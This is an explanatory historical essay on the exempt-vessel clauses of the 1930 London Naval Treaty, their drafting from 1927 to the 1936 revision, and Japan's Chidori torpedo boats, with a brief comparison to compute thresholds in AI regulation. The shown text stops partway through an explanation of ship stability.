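# Exempt vessels in the 1930 London Naval Treaty, compared with the thresholds that define regulated AI models

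## What the 1930 treaty limited and what it exempted

The London Naval Treaty (formally the International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament) was an arms-control agreement signed by the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy on 22 April 1930. Most of it ran until the end of 1936. It extended existing limits on battleships to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, mostly by capping the total tonnage a navy could own in each class. Article 8 exempted ships that met certain conditions, and a navy could build as many of these exempt vessels as it could pay for. Several navies later designed ships that only just met the conditions. Lawmakers now face a related problem with advanced AI models, whose capabilities are hard to measure, so they often settle for something easier to count.

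### The Washington Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan seemed about to begin a new battleship race, and in November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington to prevent it. The resulting treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore wider than 16 inches. The treaty limited aircraft carriers separately, with totals ranging from 135,000 tons each for the two largest navies to 60,000 each for France and Italy.

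For all other warships, the Washington treaty limited the individual ship but set no total. A navy could build any number of cruisers, as long as each weighed no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches. It could also build any number of destroyers and submarines, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*.

Hughes had also wanted to limit the total tonnage of these ships. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an essay on the naval-history blog Naval Gazing, the British believed they needed 70 cruisers to police their empire, far more than the Americans or Japanese wanted them to have, and the quarrel grew so heated that the conference dropped the idea. The remaining limits, 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, came from an existing British class, the *Hawkins* cruisers. The delegates intended them as a maximum, but navies soon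 treated them as the standard design, and the ships became known as "treaty cruisers".

Engvig concludes in *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic* that the Washington Treaty stopped capital-ship building and turned attention to cruisers, carriers and submarines. Navies that still had rivals had few other legal ways to compete. In 1927 President Coolidge called a conference at Geneva to close this gap. According to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), it failed largely because the Americans wanted a cruiser total of around 250,000 tons and the British plan needed at least twice that. By 1930 the Depression had strained every treasury, nobody wanted to repeat Geneva, and the delegates in London reached an agreement.

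### How to weigh a ship

A floating ship pushes aside its own weight in water, so navies give a ship's weight as its displacement. This weight changes from day to day as the crew uses up fuel, provisions and ammunition, so a limit in tons needs a rule about what is on board. Naval Gazing reports that the Americans at Washington objected to the obvious rule, which was to weigh each ship with an agreed fraction of its fuel and stores. Their warships had to cross the Pacific and needed much more fuel than, say, an Italian cruiser built for the Mediterranean. Under that rule, an American ship of the same treaty weight would have had less weight left for guns and armour.

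The compromise was standard displacement, which measures the ship complete with its full crew, engines, guns, ammunition, provisions, drinking water and other stores, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". (Feed water is the fresh water that boilers turn into steam.) Article 6 of the London treaty adopted this rule for all surface warships and set the ton at 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms. For submarines, the treaty also excludes lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water.

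No ship went to sea at its standard displacement, which excludes the fuel that gives a ship its range. Two vessels of 600 standard tons could therefore differ considerably in actual weight when they left harbour. A designer could add fuel without increasing the standard displacement, although the tanks and the extra hull around them still counted.

Each navy also measured its own ships, since neither treaty provided for inspection. A Naval Gazing reply to a reader estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent by reporting a false draught (the depth of hull under water), but that anything more would be obvious. This is a rule of thumb, but a useful one for judging the ships of the 1930s. A navy could also report a lower tonnage by interpreting the treaty generously. The United States listed the converted carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons when they displaced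 36,000. It argued that a separate allowance of 3,000 tons, for protecting existing ships against air and submarine attack, covered the difference.

### What London added

The London treaty extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and, for the first time, limited the total tonnage of the smaller classes of warship. These limits are called category tonnages. The figures below come from Article 16 in the official 1930 print held by the National Library of New Zealand.

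| Category | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with a gun above 6.1 inches | 180,000 tons, 18 ships at most | 146,800 tons, 15 ships at most | 108,400 tons, 12 ships at most |
| Cruisers with no gun above 6.1 inches | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |

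Dividing cruisers into two kinds settled the quarrel of 1927 by giving the Americans more of the large ships and the British more of the small ones. Japan's four figures add up to just under 70 per cent of the American total, the ratio its planners had calculated they needed to win in their home waters and had failed to get for battleships. All these limits applied to completed ships on 31 December 1936, and a navy above its total had until then to dispose of the surplus. Article 17 let navies transfer tonnage between small-gun cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the category that received it.

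Article 15 defines a cruiser as a surface warship, other than a capital ship or carrier, that exceeds 1,850 tons or has a gun above 5.1 inches. A destroyer is a surface warship that exceeds neither limit. Together, the two definitions cover every surface warship that isn't a capital ship or carrier. The destroyer category has no lower limit, so by these definitions alone a 200-ton patrol boat with one small gun is a destroyer, and its full tonnage counts. Without Article 8, a navy with an empire to patrol would have had to count its gunboats and minesweepers against the same 150,000 tons as its fleet destroyers.

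### Article 8, clause by clause

The wording here follows the same official print, at the National Library of New Zealand. The article opens with a reservation that the powers may make special agreements to bring exempt vessels back under limitation, followed by three clauses.

**Clause (a)** exempts surface warships of 600 tons standard displacement or less, with no other conditions. A 600-ton vessel with torpedo tubes and the speed of a destroyer is as exempt as a 600-ton minesweeper, and a navy may own any number of either.

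**Clause (b)** exempts surface warships of more than 600 tons and not more than 2,000, provided that they have none of four features:

1. a gun above 6.1 inches;
2. more than four guns above 3 inches;
3. design or fittings for launching torpedoes;
4. a design speed of more than twenty knots.

These limits describe a sloop or gunboat, a ship used to show the flag in distant ports, escort merchant ships and shell the shore. Without torpedoes it was little danger to a large warship, and at 20 knots it was too slow to operate with destroyers. But it could be heavier than any destroyer the treaty allowed, since its limit was 2,000 tons and a destroyer's was 1,850. It could also fire a heavier shell, because its guns could be as large as 6.1 inches, the limit for the smaller kind of cruiser, while a destroyer's could be no larger than 5.1. The treaty did not limit the number of guns of 3 inches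 or less, so a sloop could carry as many of them as would fit.

**Clause (c)** exempts auxiliary vessels, which are ships "not specifically built as fighting ships" that serve the fleet, carry troops or do other non-combat work. The phrase comes from Article XI of the Washington Treaty, which exempted such ships from the 10,000-ton limit without setting other conditions. In 1930 the delegates kept the phrase but added a list of nine features that exempt ships must not have, the first four of which are those in clause (b).

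| | Clause (b): warships of 600 to 2,000 tons | Clause (c): auxiliary vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement | 2,000 tons at most | no limit |
| Largest gun | 6.1 inches | 6.1 inches |
| Guns above 3 inches | four at most | four at most |
| Torpedo launching | forbidden | forbidden |
| Design speed | twenty knots at most | twenty knots at most |
| Armour plate | no rule | forbidden |
| Minelaying | no rule | forbidden |
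| Taking aircraft on board from the air | no rule | forbidden |
| Aircraft-launching apparatus (catapults) | no rule | limited in number and position |
| Aircraft operated at sea | no rule | three at most, if the ship can launch them |

The table shows that a sloop may have armour, mines and aircraft while a supply ship may not, even though the sloop is a warship. This is probably because of the sloop's size. On a ship of at most 2,000 tons, armour reduces the weight available for guns, engines or stores, and there is hardly room for more than one or two aircraft. The tonnage limit therefore prevents much of what clause (c) needs five extra conditions to prevent. An auxiliary vessel may weigh 15,000 tons, so without those conditions a navy could have called an armoured raider or a fast conversion to an aircraft carrier a "tender" and built it without counting it towards any total. Clause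 (b) did not exempt small aircraft carriers either, because Article 3 of the treaty redefined a carrier as a ship built exclusively to carry, launch and land aircraft, "whatever its displacement". This ended the Washington rule that excluded ships of less than 10,000 tons from the definition.

Small differences in wording mattered to designers. The bans on torpedoes and mines cover ships "designed or fitted" to launch them, so they apply whether the equipment is installed during construction or in a later refit. The speed rule covers only the speed a ship is designed for, so a sloop designed for twenty knots would still satisfy the rule as written if it went slightly faster on trial with its tanks partly empty.

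The catapult rule is unclear. An auxiliary vessel may not mount more than one catapult on the centre line "or two, one on each broadside". This could mean that the broadside pair is also forbidden, or that a ship may have at most one catapult on the centre line or two on the sides. The widely used transcription in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* can also mislead readers, because it prints the last two features as separate paragraphs of Article 8. Taken literally, that layout would exempt any ship with two catapults on the centre line.

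### Notices and named ships

Article 10 required each power to tell the others about a new warship within a month of laying the keel, and again within a month of completion. The notice gave the ship's class, standard displacement, main dimensions, draught and largest gun. Capital ships and carriers had their own reporting rules from 1922. The powers did not have to report exempt vessels.

A navy therefore decided for itself whether a ship was exempt, and did not have to report its figures to the other powers. If it declared 600 tons and the ship came out at 650, the other powers had no treaty document to compare with what their attachés saw in port. Even a full Article 10 notice would have been a weak check, since it leaves out speed, torpedo tubes and the number of guns, which are three of the four features that clause (b) restricts.

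Some existing ships fitted no clause and still did not belong among the cruisers and destroyers. For these the delegates wrote a list. Annex III, in the print at the National Library of New Zealand, names 57 special vessels with their type and tonnage, and Article 12 allowed their owners to keep them outside the limits. The list comes to about 243,000 tons:

| Power | Special vessels | Tons |
|---|---|---|
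| United States | 14 | 91,496 |
| Japan | 8 | 61,430 |
| British Commonwealth | 7 | 49,561 |
| France | 21 | 28,644 |
| Italy | 7 | 11,960 |

The listed ships vary widely. The American entries include five tenders and two yachts, the British entries three monitors (slow ships built around very heavy guns), and the Japanese entries five old cruisers of 7,000 to 9,000 tons each. The Indian sloop *Clive*, at 2,021 tons, and the Italian sloop *Campania*, at 2,070, were just too heavy for clause (b). A few entries look unnecessary, such as the French despatch vessels *Aisne* and *Marne*, which at 600 tons each already met clause (a).

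Article 12 exempted certain ships by name rather than by description, so navies could not design new ships to fit the exemption. Any other ship that a navy built, adapted or bought for the same purposes counted as a cruiser or destroyer, according to its characteristics, unless it qualified under Article 8. Only Japan could replace any of its named ships. It could build two ships of up to 5,000 tons each, two and a half times the limit for sloops, to replace the old minelayers *Aso* and *Tokiwa*. The new ships had to meet the same four conditions as sloops under clause (b), including a maximum speed of twenty knots.

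### Which powers the treaty bound

Part II of the treaty's five parts, which the delegates wrote for all five powers, contains Article 8, the displacement rule, the duty of notice and the provisions on special vessels. The category tonnages are in Part III, whose opening words name only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. France and Italy refused that part, and Naval Gazing notes that both were then working on new types between destroyer and cruiser. Article 21 allowed any of the other three powers to raise its totals if building by an outside power threatened its security, and the remaining two could then raise theirs in proportion.

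Even Part II seems to have bound only three powers in practice. Under Article 24, as printed in the copy at the National Library of New Zealand, Part II took effect for France and Italy only when each deposited its ratification. The treaty record in UK Parliament's *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* dates the treaty's entry into force to 31 December 1930, when the Irish Free State completed the Commonwealth's ratifications. The record lists no French or Italian ratification before 6 November 1936, eight weeks before the treaty expired.

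That late entry is doubtful. On the same day, the signatories issued a joint statement on submarine warfare, which the Polish law gazette, Dziennik Ustaw, printed in three languages as *Protokół dotyczący przepisów o akcji wojennej łodzi podwodnych*. The statement opens by saying that the treaty "has not been ratified by all the signatories", and it records only one thing about France and Italy, that they had confirmed the submarine rules of Part IV. The British record probably lists that confirmation as a ratification.

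The treaty set no category tonnage limits for France and Italy, so their small ships needed no exemption. Both nevertheless built torpedo boats that they declared at about 600 tons. One possible reason is the last paragraph of Article 24, which refers to a future agreement that would bring the two countries under Part III as well. Under such an agreement, exempt vessels would not count toward their tonnage limits.

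### A gunboat of 1,500 tons and 21 knots

Suppose a navy bound by Part III plans a gunboat of 1,500 tons standard displacement, designed for 21 knots, with four 5-inch guns and no torpedo tubes.

The gunboat is 900 tons too heavy for clause (a). It meets clause (b)'s conditions on weight, guns and torpedoes, but it is too fast, and one forbidden feature is enough to disqualify a ship. The navy might call it a despatch vessel and claim clause (c), but it was designed to fight, and clause (c) has the same twenty-knot limit. Annex III does not apply to new ships. The gunboat is therefore not exempt, and the navy must report the laying of its keel within a month.

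A 1,500-ton ship with 5-inch guns counts as a destroyer and takes up 1 per cent of the American or British destroyer tonnage, or 1.4 per cent of the Japanese. Article 16, in the print at the National Library of New Zealand, allows only 16 per cent of destroyer tonnage to go into ships of *over* 1,500 tons, but that limit does not apply to a ship of exactly 1,500 tons. With 6-inch guns, the same hull would be a smaller-gun cruiser, because any gun above 5.1 inches makes a ship a cruiser. With 8-inch guns, if it could carry them, it would use up one of the 12, 15 or 18 places for large-gun cruisers, depending on the country.

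If the designers reduce the gunboat's speed by one knot, to 20, it meets clause (b), and its 1,500 tons no longer count toward the treaty limits. The navy may build any number of these ships without reporting them. It may also replace the 5-inch guns with 6-inch ones, which would have made the 21-knot ship a cruiser but does not affect the slower ship's exemption. The ship's usefulness in war does not change so sharply between 20 and 21 knots. A navy that cared more about speed could keep the 21 knots, or go to 30, and still have an exempt ship by shrinking it to 600 tons.

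### The same terms in AI policy

The 600 tons and the twenty knots are thresholds, fixed values at which a legal duty or limit begins or ends. Tonnage is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure, in this case fighting power. For AI models the usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Writers on AI policy cite the interwar treaties because they were also an attempt by rival powers to set numerical limits on a technology in which they were competing. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, uses this history to warn against a binding agreement, because Japan withdrew in 1934, after the other powers had shaped their fleets around limits that it no longer accepted.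 It adds that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable numbers inside it) indicates little about what the model can do. Training compute is a different measure from parameter count, however, and the comparison also overstates how well tonnage measured fighting power. The delegates of 1930 did not rely on tonnage alone, and above 600 tons they also considered guns, torpedoes and speed.

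## How the exemptions were drafted and then redrawn, 1927 to 1936

Several of the limits in Article 8 go back to a plan that Britain brought to the failed Geneva conference of 1927. The naval powers changed the figures in London in 1930 and again in 1936, partly to close gaps found in the definitions.

### The British scheme of 1927

The American, British and Japanese delegates met from 20 June to 4 August 1927, according to the U.S. State Department's *Three-Power Conference at Geneva for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. Just after the opening session, the British proposed to sort all warships into classes and to limit the size and guns of the ships in each. Hansard (1927) prints the scheme as the Admiralty gave it to Parliament on 6 July. The table in that answer contains no national totals, only limits on the individual ship. Four of its classes cover much the same ships as Article 8:

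| British class, 1927 | Standard displacement | Largest gun | Torpedoes | Design speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo boats | 400 tons at most | 3 inches | allowed | no rule |
| Sloops and minesweepers | 1,500 tons at most | 5 inches | forbidden | no rule |
| River gunboats | 750 tons at most | 5 inches | forbidden | no rule |
| Fleet auxiliaries | no limit | 6 inches | forbidden | 20 knots at most |

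The British described a torpedo boat as a small destroyer "lacking in sea keeping qualities", meaning it coped badly with rough water. The class included every surface vessel of 400 tons or less that used torpedoes. A boat that small, with no gun larger than 3 inches, could not substitute for a real destroyer. Clause (a) of the 1930 article raised the tonnage limit to 600 and dropped the limit on guns.

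The maximum size of a sloop also rose, from 1,500 tons to 2,000, and its largest permitted gun from 5 inches to 6.1. The British scheme allowed 1,400 tons for an ordinary destroyer and 1,750 for a flotilla leader (a larger destroyer that carried the group's commander), and the London treaty allowed 1,500 and 1,850. Between 1927 and 1930 the size limit therefore rose by 50 per cent for torpedo boats and 33 per cent for sloops, but by only 6 or 7 per cent for destroyers, which counted against the category tonnages. A cautious draftsman would have raised the destroyer limits more than the exempt ones, because a navy that built a bigger destroyer had less tonnage left for the next one, while nothing except the size limit restrained an exempt vessel.

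In 1927 the British wanted the twenty-knot rule only for fleet auxiliaries, which ranged from tugs and fuel ships to transports for troops or aircraft. They described sloops loosely as vessels of medium speed. By 1930 the rule covered both classes. The extra tenth of an inch in the gun limit raises it from 6 inches to 155 millimetres, a French gun size, and has nothing to do with small ships. Article 5 of the London treaty, in the text at NavWeaps, made the same change to the Washington rules on aircraft carriers.

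River gunboats lost their separate class. In a note to their scheme, the British had promised to leave alone any existing agreements about patrol craft on inland waters. (Britain and the United States had restricted armed ships on the Great Lakes since 1817.) The reservation for "special agreements" at the start of Article 8 may be left over from that promise.

The conference broke down over cruisers, but *Peace and Disarmament*, a comparative history of the Geneva talks, argues that the talks helped prepare the way for the agreements of 1930. The small-ship clauses support this view, because the British had drafted the torpedo ban, the speed limit and the paired limits on displacement and gun size three years before the treaty was signed.

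### Trade protection and the American admirals

The treaty does not record which delegation asked for which figure, but the reasons for keeping small ships out of the totals are easier to find. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, describes the small cruiser squadron that Britain kept in the Americas before 1914 as a colonial police force that also supported British trade by showing the flag. A second reason came from the war, when German submarines came close to defeating the Allies. Stopping them took very large numbers of destroyers and escorts, more than Britain could supply without American help. If sloops had counted against Britain's 150,000 tons of destroyers, fifty 1,000-ton sloops would have used a third of that total.

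Admiral William V. Pratt, who commanded the United States Fleet, was an American naval adviser at the conference. He was about to become Chief of Naval Operations, the head of the navy, so he would help to negotiate the treaty and then decide what to build under it. The Senate's Committee on Naval Affairs heard Pratt and 24 other witnesses between 14 and 29 May 1930, and the U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930) summarises their testimony.

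Pratt distinguished a country's sea strength "in the broad", which includes matters such as trade routes, from its "fleet combat strength". Pratt thought only the second was definite and measurable. If negotiators also considered trade routes, Pratt believed, each side would have a good argument for more ships, and they would never reach a friendly agreement. Pratt also wanted American cruisers to stay with the fleet rather than scatter to guard shipping.

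Together, these two views make a case for an unlimited class of sloop, whether or not Pratt put it to the senators in that form. If the cruisers stay with the fleet, other ships must patrol the trade routes and visit foreign ports, and clause (b) let the navy build those ships without giving up any fleet tonnage. The clause also follows Pratt's distinction, since a ship with no torpedoes and a speed of twenty knots adds little to a fleet in battle. Clause (a) does not, because it exempted even a fast torpedo boat of 600 tons, which is a danger to any battleship that comes within range.

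Ten admirals told the committee that combat strength alone was the wrong basis for comparing navies. The U.S. Senate summary lists one of them, Hilary Jones, on both sides of the question. Jones accepted combat tonnage as the only practical basis for an agreement but wanted the negotiators to consider geography and the American lack of bases too. Rear Admiral Standley pointed out that a war might end without a fleet battle, and that the country would need an additional force to patrol its trade routes throughout the war. Sloops could do some of this work, but a ship limited to twenty knots could not catch or escape an enemy cruiser. Most of these officers asked for the freedom to use their tonnage on whatever ships they chose, and the exemption was a poor substitute for that.

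Rear Admiral Chase testified that even combat strength was "not susceptible of exact computation". He said the only fair method was to give each navy the same tonnage and let it build what it needed, perhaps with limits on the size of ships and guns. Pratt, who thought combat strength could be measured, said that an American navy equal to the British ton for ton would have equal combat strength, as far as anyone could achieve it. Both men would have counted tons, though Pratt saw tonnage as a measure of combat strength and Chase saw it as a substitute for measuring it. The Senate consented to the treaty on 21 July.

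### Were the limits drawn around French ships?

According to a common account of clause (b), the delegates set the 2,000-ton limit to fit the French *Bougainville* class, colonial sloops that France was then starting to build. Writers tend to repeat this without citing any record of the conference. The ships' size and guns are consistent with the account. They were just under 2,000 tons and carried three 5.5-inch guns, which put them within the 1930 limits but over the British scheme's limits of 1,500 tons and 5-inch guns.

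The other evidence does not fit well with the claim that the exemption was written to accommodate the French ships. The British had proposed a class of torpedo-free sloops in 1927, so the French ships can at most explain why its limits rose. The *Bougainville* design was several knots slower than the treaty allowed and had one gun fewer. The Americans later used the whole allowance in their *Erie* class, with four 6-inch guns and a speed of twenty knots. France also did not need the exemption, since it had refused the category tonnages. If the delegates had wanted to accommodate existing ships, they would also have had reason to set a slightly higher limit, so that they did not have to list the sloops *Clive* and *Campania* as special vessels. The French ships may have influenced the figure of 2,000 tons, but without a document from the negotiations, this is a guess based on a near match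 in tonnage.

France did get special treatment for 17 older despatch vessels, small ships that carried messages, escorted convoys and patrolled. Annex III lists two of them at 600 tons, three at 604 and twelve at 644, a total of 10,740 tons. The annex gives no reasons, but the definitions suggest one. A ship of 604 tons is too heavy for clause (a), so it has to pass all four tests in clause (b). These vessels were First World War escorts that made about twenty knots, and a slightly higher design speed would have disqualified them. Listing them also meant that France didn't have to argue over their original design papers.

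This still does not explain why France listed *Aisne* and *Marne*, which were exempt anyway at 600 tons. France probably listed ships by class rather than checking each one, since these two and the three at 604 tons were near-sisters, all named after rivers.

The delegates exempted the old ships by name instead of raising the limit in clause (a) to 650 tons. The higher limit would have covered all 17 French ships and two Italian monitors that were five tons over the existing limit, but it would also have given every navy another 50 tons for each new torpedo boat. France could not replace the listed vessels under the same exception, so it would disappear as they wore out.

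### Aircraft carriers below 10,000 tons

The Washington definition of an aircraft carrier left out small ships, so a navy could build them without counting them toward its carrier total. Japan set out to do so, and in late 1929 it began the *Ryujo*, with a planned displacement of about 8,000 tons. Under that definition, the ship would have left Japan's whole allowance of 81,000 tons free for larger carriers.

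The gap was known at the time. Hansard records that the British scheme of 1927 defined a carrier as a warship designed "for the specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft", with a deck for launching and landing them. The scheme set a maximum of 25,000 tons and no minimum, so it would have closed the gap more than two years before Japan began the *Ryujo* if the Geneva conference had adopted it.

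In London a special committee worked on the definition until the last days of the conference. The Poverty Bay Herald's *The Naval Conference* (1930) reported on 14 April, eight days before the signing, that the delegates had unanimously adopted the committee's report after making important changes. Article 3 of the treaty has almost the same wording as the British scheme but adds "whatever its displacement". Japan now had to count the *Ryujo*, which was still under construction, toward its carrier tonnage. That gave Japan good reason to fit more aircraft on the ship, which received a second hangar that roughly doubled the number it could carry.

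The revised definition also had a weakness, the word "exclusive". Article 3, in the text at NavWeaps, provides that a flight deck does not turn a cruiser or destroyer into a carrier unless the ship was designed or adapted exclusively as one. A cruiser with guns at one end and a flight deck at the other would therefore have remained a cruiser. The delegates anticipated this and allowed such decks on at most a quarter of each navy's cruiser tonnage. For the United States, that was still more than 80,000 tons, compared with 135,000 tons for its carriers.

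### The League of Nations takes over the wording

A League of Nations commission in Geneva had spent years preparing a disarmament treaty for all countries. It completed a draft on 9 December 1930, less than eight months after the signing in London, and the League's *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932) reprints it. The first annex to the draft's naval chapter, headed "Exempt vessels", repeats Article 8 of the London treaty with all its figures. A footnote describes the chapter's figures as illustrations, most of them from the Washington and London treaties. The reprint also numbers the two rules on launching aircraft as the eighth and ninth features forbidden to auxiliary vessels, which confirms that they belong to clause (c).

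The draft would have applied the exemptions to navies of every size, though they had not been designed for that. It limited each country's total naval tonnage, not counting exempt and special vessels. Ten torpedo boats of 600 tons would have added well under 1 per cent to the British fleet of more than a million tons. For a country with a limit of 20,000 tons, the same ten boats would have added 30 per cent.

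Britain offered the disarmament conference a new draft in March 1933. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933) repeats the list in its annexes. Both League texts misprint the London treaty's "adapted" as "adopted" in the phrase about auxiliaries "designed or adopted" to operate aircraft. The British draft also used the exemption in a new way, by setting the limits of the smaller naval powers at the tonnage they had reported to the League for 1932, minus their exempt and special vessels. The torpedo boats such a country already owned would have added nothing to its limit, but it could have kept them and built more. The conference ended without adopting either draft, so nobody found out how small navies would have used the clause.

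### The second London treaty

The naval powers met in London again in December 1935, because the treaty of 1930 was due to expire a year later. Japan left the conference on 15 January 1936, and without Japan the others could not agree on limits to fleet size. On 25 March the United States, France, Britain and several British dominions signed a treaty that limited the size and guns of individual ships but not total tonnage. Its first article, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, redefined all the classes of vessel.

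Cruisers and destroyers became "light surface vessels", a class that had already appeared as an alternative in the League's 1930 draft. Clause (b) ships became "minor war vessels", and auxiliaries kept their name. The category of exempt vessels disappeared because there was no limit on total tonnage to exempt them from.

| | 1930 | 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| Warships outside every other class because of their size alone | 600 tons or less | 100 tons or less |
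| Slow warships without torpedoes: displacement | over 600, up to 2,000 tons | over 100, up to 2,000 tons |
| The same: guns above 3 inches | four at most | any number |
| The same: design speed | 20 knots at most | 20 knots at most |
| Auxiliaries: guns above 3 inches | four at most | eight at most |
| Auxiliaries: design speed | 20 knots at most | 28 knots at most |
| Auxiliaries: minelaying | forbidden | no rule |
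| Auxiliaries: aircraft | three at most, if the ship can launch them | any number, unless aircraft are the ship's main purpose |

Most of these changes relaxed the rules. Perhaps the most striking was the eight-knot increase in the speed allowed for auxiliaries. In 1930, a fast, well-armed supply ship that was exempt from the limits would have given a navy an extra cruiser. By 1936, navies could build as many small cruisers as they liked, so they gained little by disguising one. Only the definition of small torpedo-carrying warships became clearly stricter.

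A 600-ton torpedo boat with 5-inch guns was exempt under clause (a), and its owner did not have to report it. Under the 1936 definitions, it was a light surface vessel, in the same sub-category as full-sized destroyers, which covered ships of up to 3,000 tons with guns no larger than 6.1 inches. It was too heavy for the new small craft class, which was limited to vessels of 100 tons or less. It could not be a minor war vessel because it launched torpedoes, or an auxiliary because it was built to fight.

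The new classification required navies to disclose their plans for such boats, though it did not limit how many they could build. The owner had to include the boat in an annual building programme and then send the other powers its particulars at least four months before laying the keel. The particulars included the design speed and the numbers of torpedo tubes and guns, all of which the 1930 notices had omitted. If the owner made an important change to the plans before work began, it had to wait another four months. Within a month of completion it had to send the same particulars for the finished ship. The other powers could then compare what a navy had promised with what it said it had built, but they still had no right to inspect the ship.

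Sloops and auxiliaries came under a lighter rule. Each power had to send the others a list of them with the same particulars and update it every January, but it did not have to wait before building. This made the twenty-knot limit much less important. Under the 1930 treaty, a sloop designed for 21 knots counted in full against its owner's tonnage limit, whereas in 1936 the extra knot meant only some paperwork and a four-month delay.

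The drafters also revised the carrier definition again, to cover any ship designed or adapted "primarily" to carry and operate aircraft, with or without a flight deck. The word "primarily" was new, and it ruled out the argument that a ship was not a carrier because it also had another function. The definition now covered seaplane carriers, which the 1930 wording had left out because they had no landing deck.

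Elsewhere the drafters banned ships near a boundary. Any warship of more than 10,000 tons, other than a carrier or an auxiliary, counted as a capital ship, but until 1943 no navy could lay down one of this kind below 17,500 tons. The 7,500-ton gap prevented navies from building a slightly oversized cruiser and calling it a small battleship. Navies also could not build light surface vessels of more than 8,000 tons until 1943, unless building by another power threatened their country's security. The American navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, disliked giving up large cruisers. In a memorandum included in a telegram from the U.S. State Department (1936), the Board asked for wording that would not imply a permanent end to the type. The final text states that the restriction carries no promise for the years after 1942.

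The 1930 treaty had no such empty range at 600 tons, so a ship one ton over the line could go straight from exempt vessel to destroyer. An empty range would have been hard to create there because navies had useful ships of almost every size between a patrol boat and a destroyer, whereas few wanted a 14,000-ton warship.

Hall concludes that the naval treaties failed because they were "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive". The 1936 treaty filled some of the technical gaps but left a larger geographical one, because Italy and Japan did not sign it in March 1936. Japan's small carrier had prompted one of the technical changes, and Japan had also built torpedo boats under clause (a). Its duty to notify the other naval powers of its new warships ended when the earlier treaties lapsed at the end of 1936.

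## Japan's Chidori-class torpedo boats and the capsizing of the Tomozuru

In 1931 the Japanese navy was planning new destroyers within the 105,500 tons that the London treaty allowed it. According to Kobayashi's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, an engineering case study, the naval headquarters asked for two types, one of 1,400 tons and one of 1,000. The larger became the *Hatsuharu* class. The navy cancelled the smaller one, which would have counted in full against the destroyer total, and replaced it with a ship small enough to be exempt under clause (a) of Article 8. It called the new ship a torpedo boat, a type it had last built around the time of the 1904–05 war with Russia. The name had no legal effect, since clause (a) depends only on weight. The boats were to do the work of second-class destroyers, the navy's term for its smaller destroyers, in Japan's coastal waters.

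The navy planned twenty boats and ordered the first four in its 1931 programme. At 600 tons each, the twenty would have totalled 12,000 tons, or 11.4 per cent of the destroyer allowance, in effect raising it to 117,500 tons. Japan's destroyer tonnage would have risen from 70 to 78 per cent of the American or British total, as long as those two navies built no such boats. Within the treaty limits, 12,000 tons was enough for eight destroyers of 1,500 tons. The twenty boats would have carried 60 guns, as many as ten of the large *Fubuki* destroyers that Japan had designed in the 1920s.

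### A destroyer's weapons on 600 tons

According to Kobayashi, the requirement was for a ship of 600 tons standard displacement with a speed of 30 knots, a range of 3,000 miles at 14 knots, three 12.7 cm (5-inch) guns and four torpedo tubes. The weight limit was the only constraint on the designers.

The designers saved weight by welding the hull, which needs less metal than riveting overlapped plates, by using light alloys, and by trimming the engines and weapons where they could. Other decisions used up these savings. The guns were in the same type of turret as a destroyer's, the sides of the hull were raised to keep out the sea, and the crew had better quarters than on older destroyers. Each armament department at headquarters also asked for its own elaborate equipment.

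According to Navypedia's *Tomozuru torpedo boats*, the weapons made up 22.7 per cent of the displacement, or about 120 tons. Guns and torpedo tubes sit on or above the deck, while engines sit near the bottom. Cutting engine weight while keeping heavy turrets on deck therefore raises the ship's centre of gravity, even if the total weight stays within the limit.

Sources give different figures for the Chidori class's standard displacement. Kobayashi and an early press report, the Otago Daily Times' *No Survivors* (1934), give 527 tons, while Navypedia gives 535. These are probably the same weight in different units, because 527 treaty tons of 1,016 kilograms make 535 metric tonnes. Reference works that print 535 long tons seem to have mistaken the metric figure for the treaty one.

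### Metacentric height

A ship's weight acts downwards through its centre of gravity. The water pushes upwards through the centre of buoyancy, which is the middle of the underwater part of the hull. When a wave tilts the ship, more of the hull goes under on the lower side, so the centre of buoyancy moves that way. The upward push now acts to one side of the weight, and the two forces turn the ship back upright.

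A vertical line drawn up from the new centre of buoyancy crosses the middle line of the hull at a point called the metacentre. For small tilts this point hardly moves. The metacentric height is the distance from the centre of gravity up to the metacentre, and the larger it is, the more strongly the ship resists tilting. If the centre of gravity is above the metacentre, the ship cannot float upright.

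In *Theoretical Procedure on the Hydrostatic Stability of Ships*, Hori works through the simplest case, a floating timber with a rectangular cross-section, whose stability depends only on its breadth and material. A timber half as dense as water floats level only if it is at least 1.22 times as wide as it is deep, so a square one rolls onto an edge.

For small tilts, the turning force that brings a ship upright is given by

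righting moment = displacement × metacentric height × sine of the angle of tilt.

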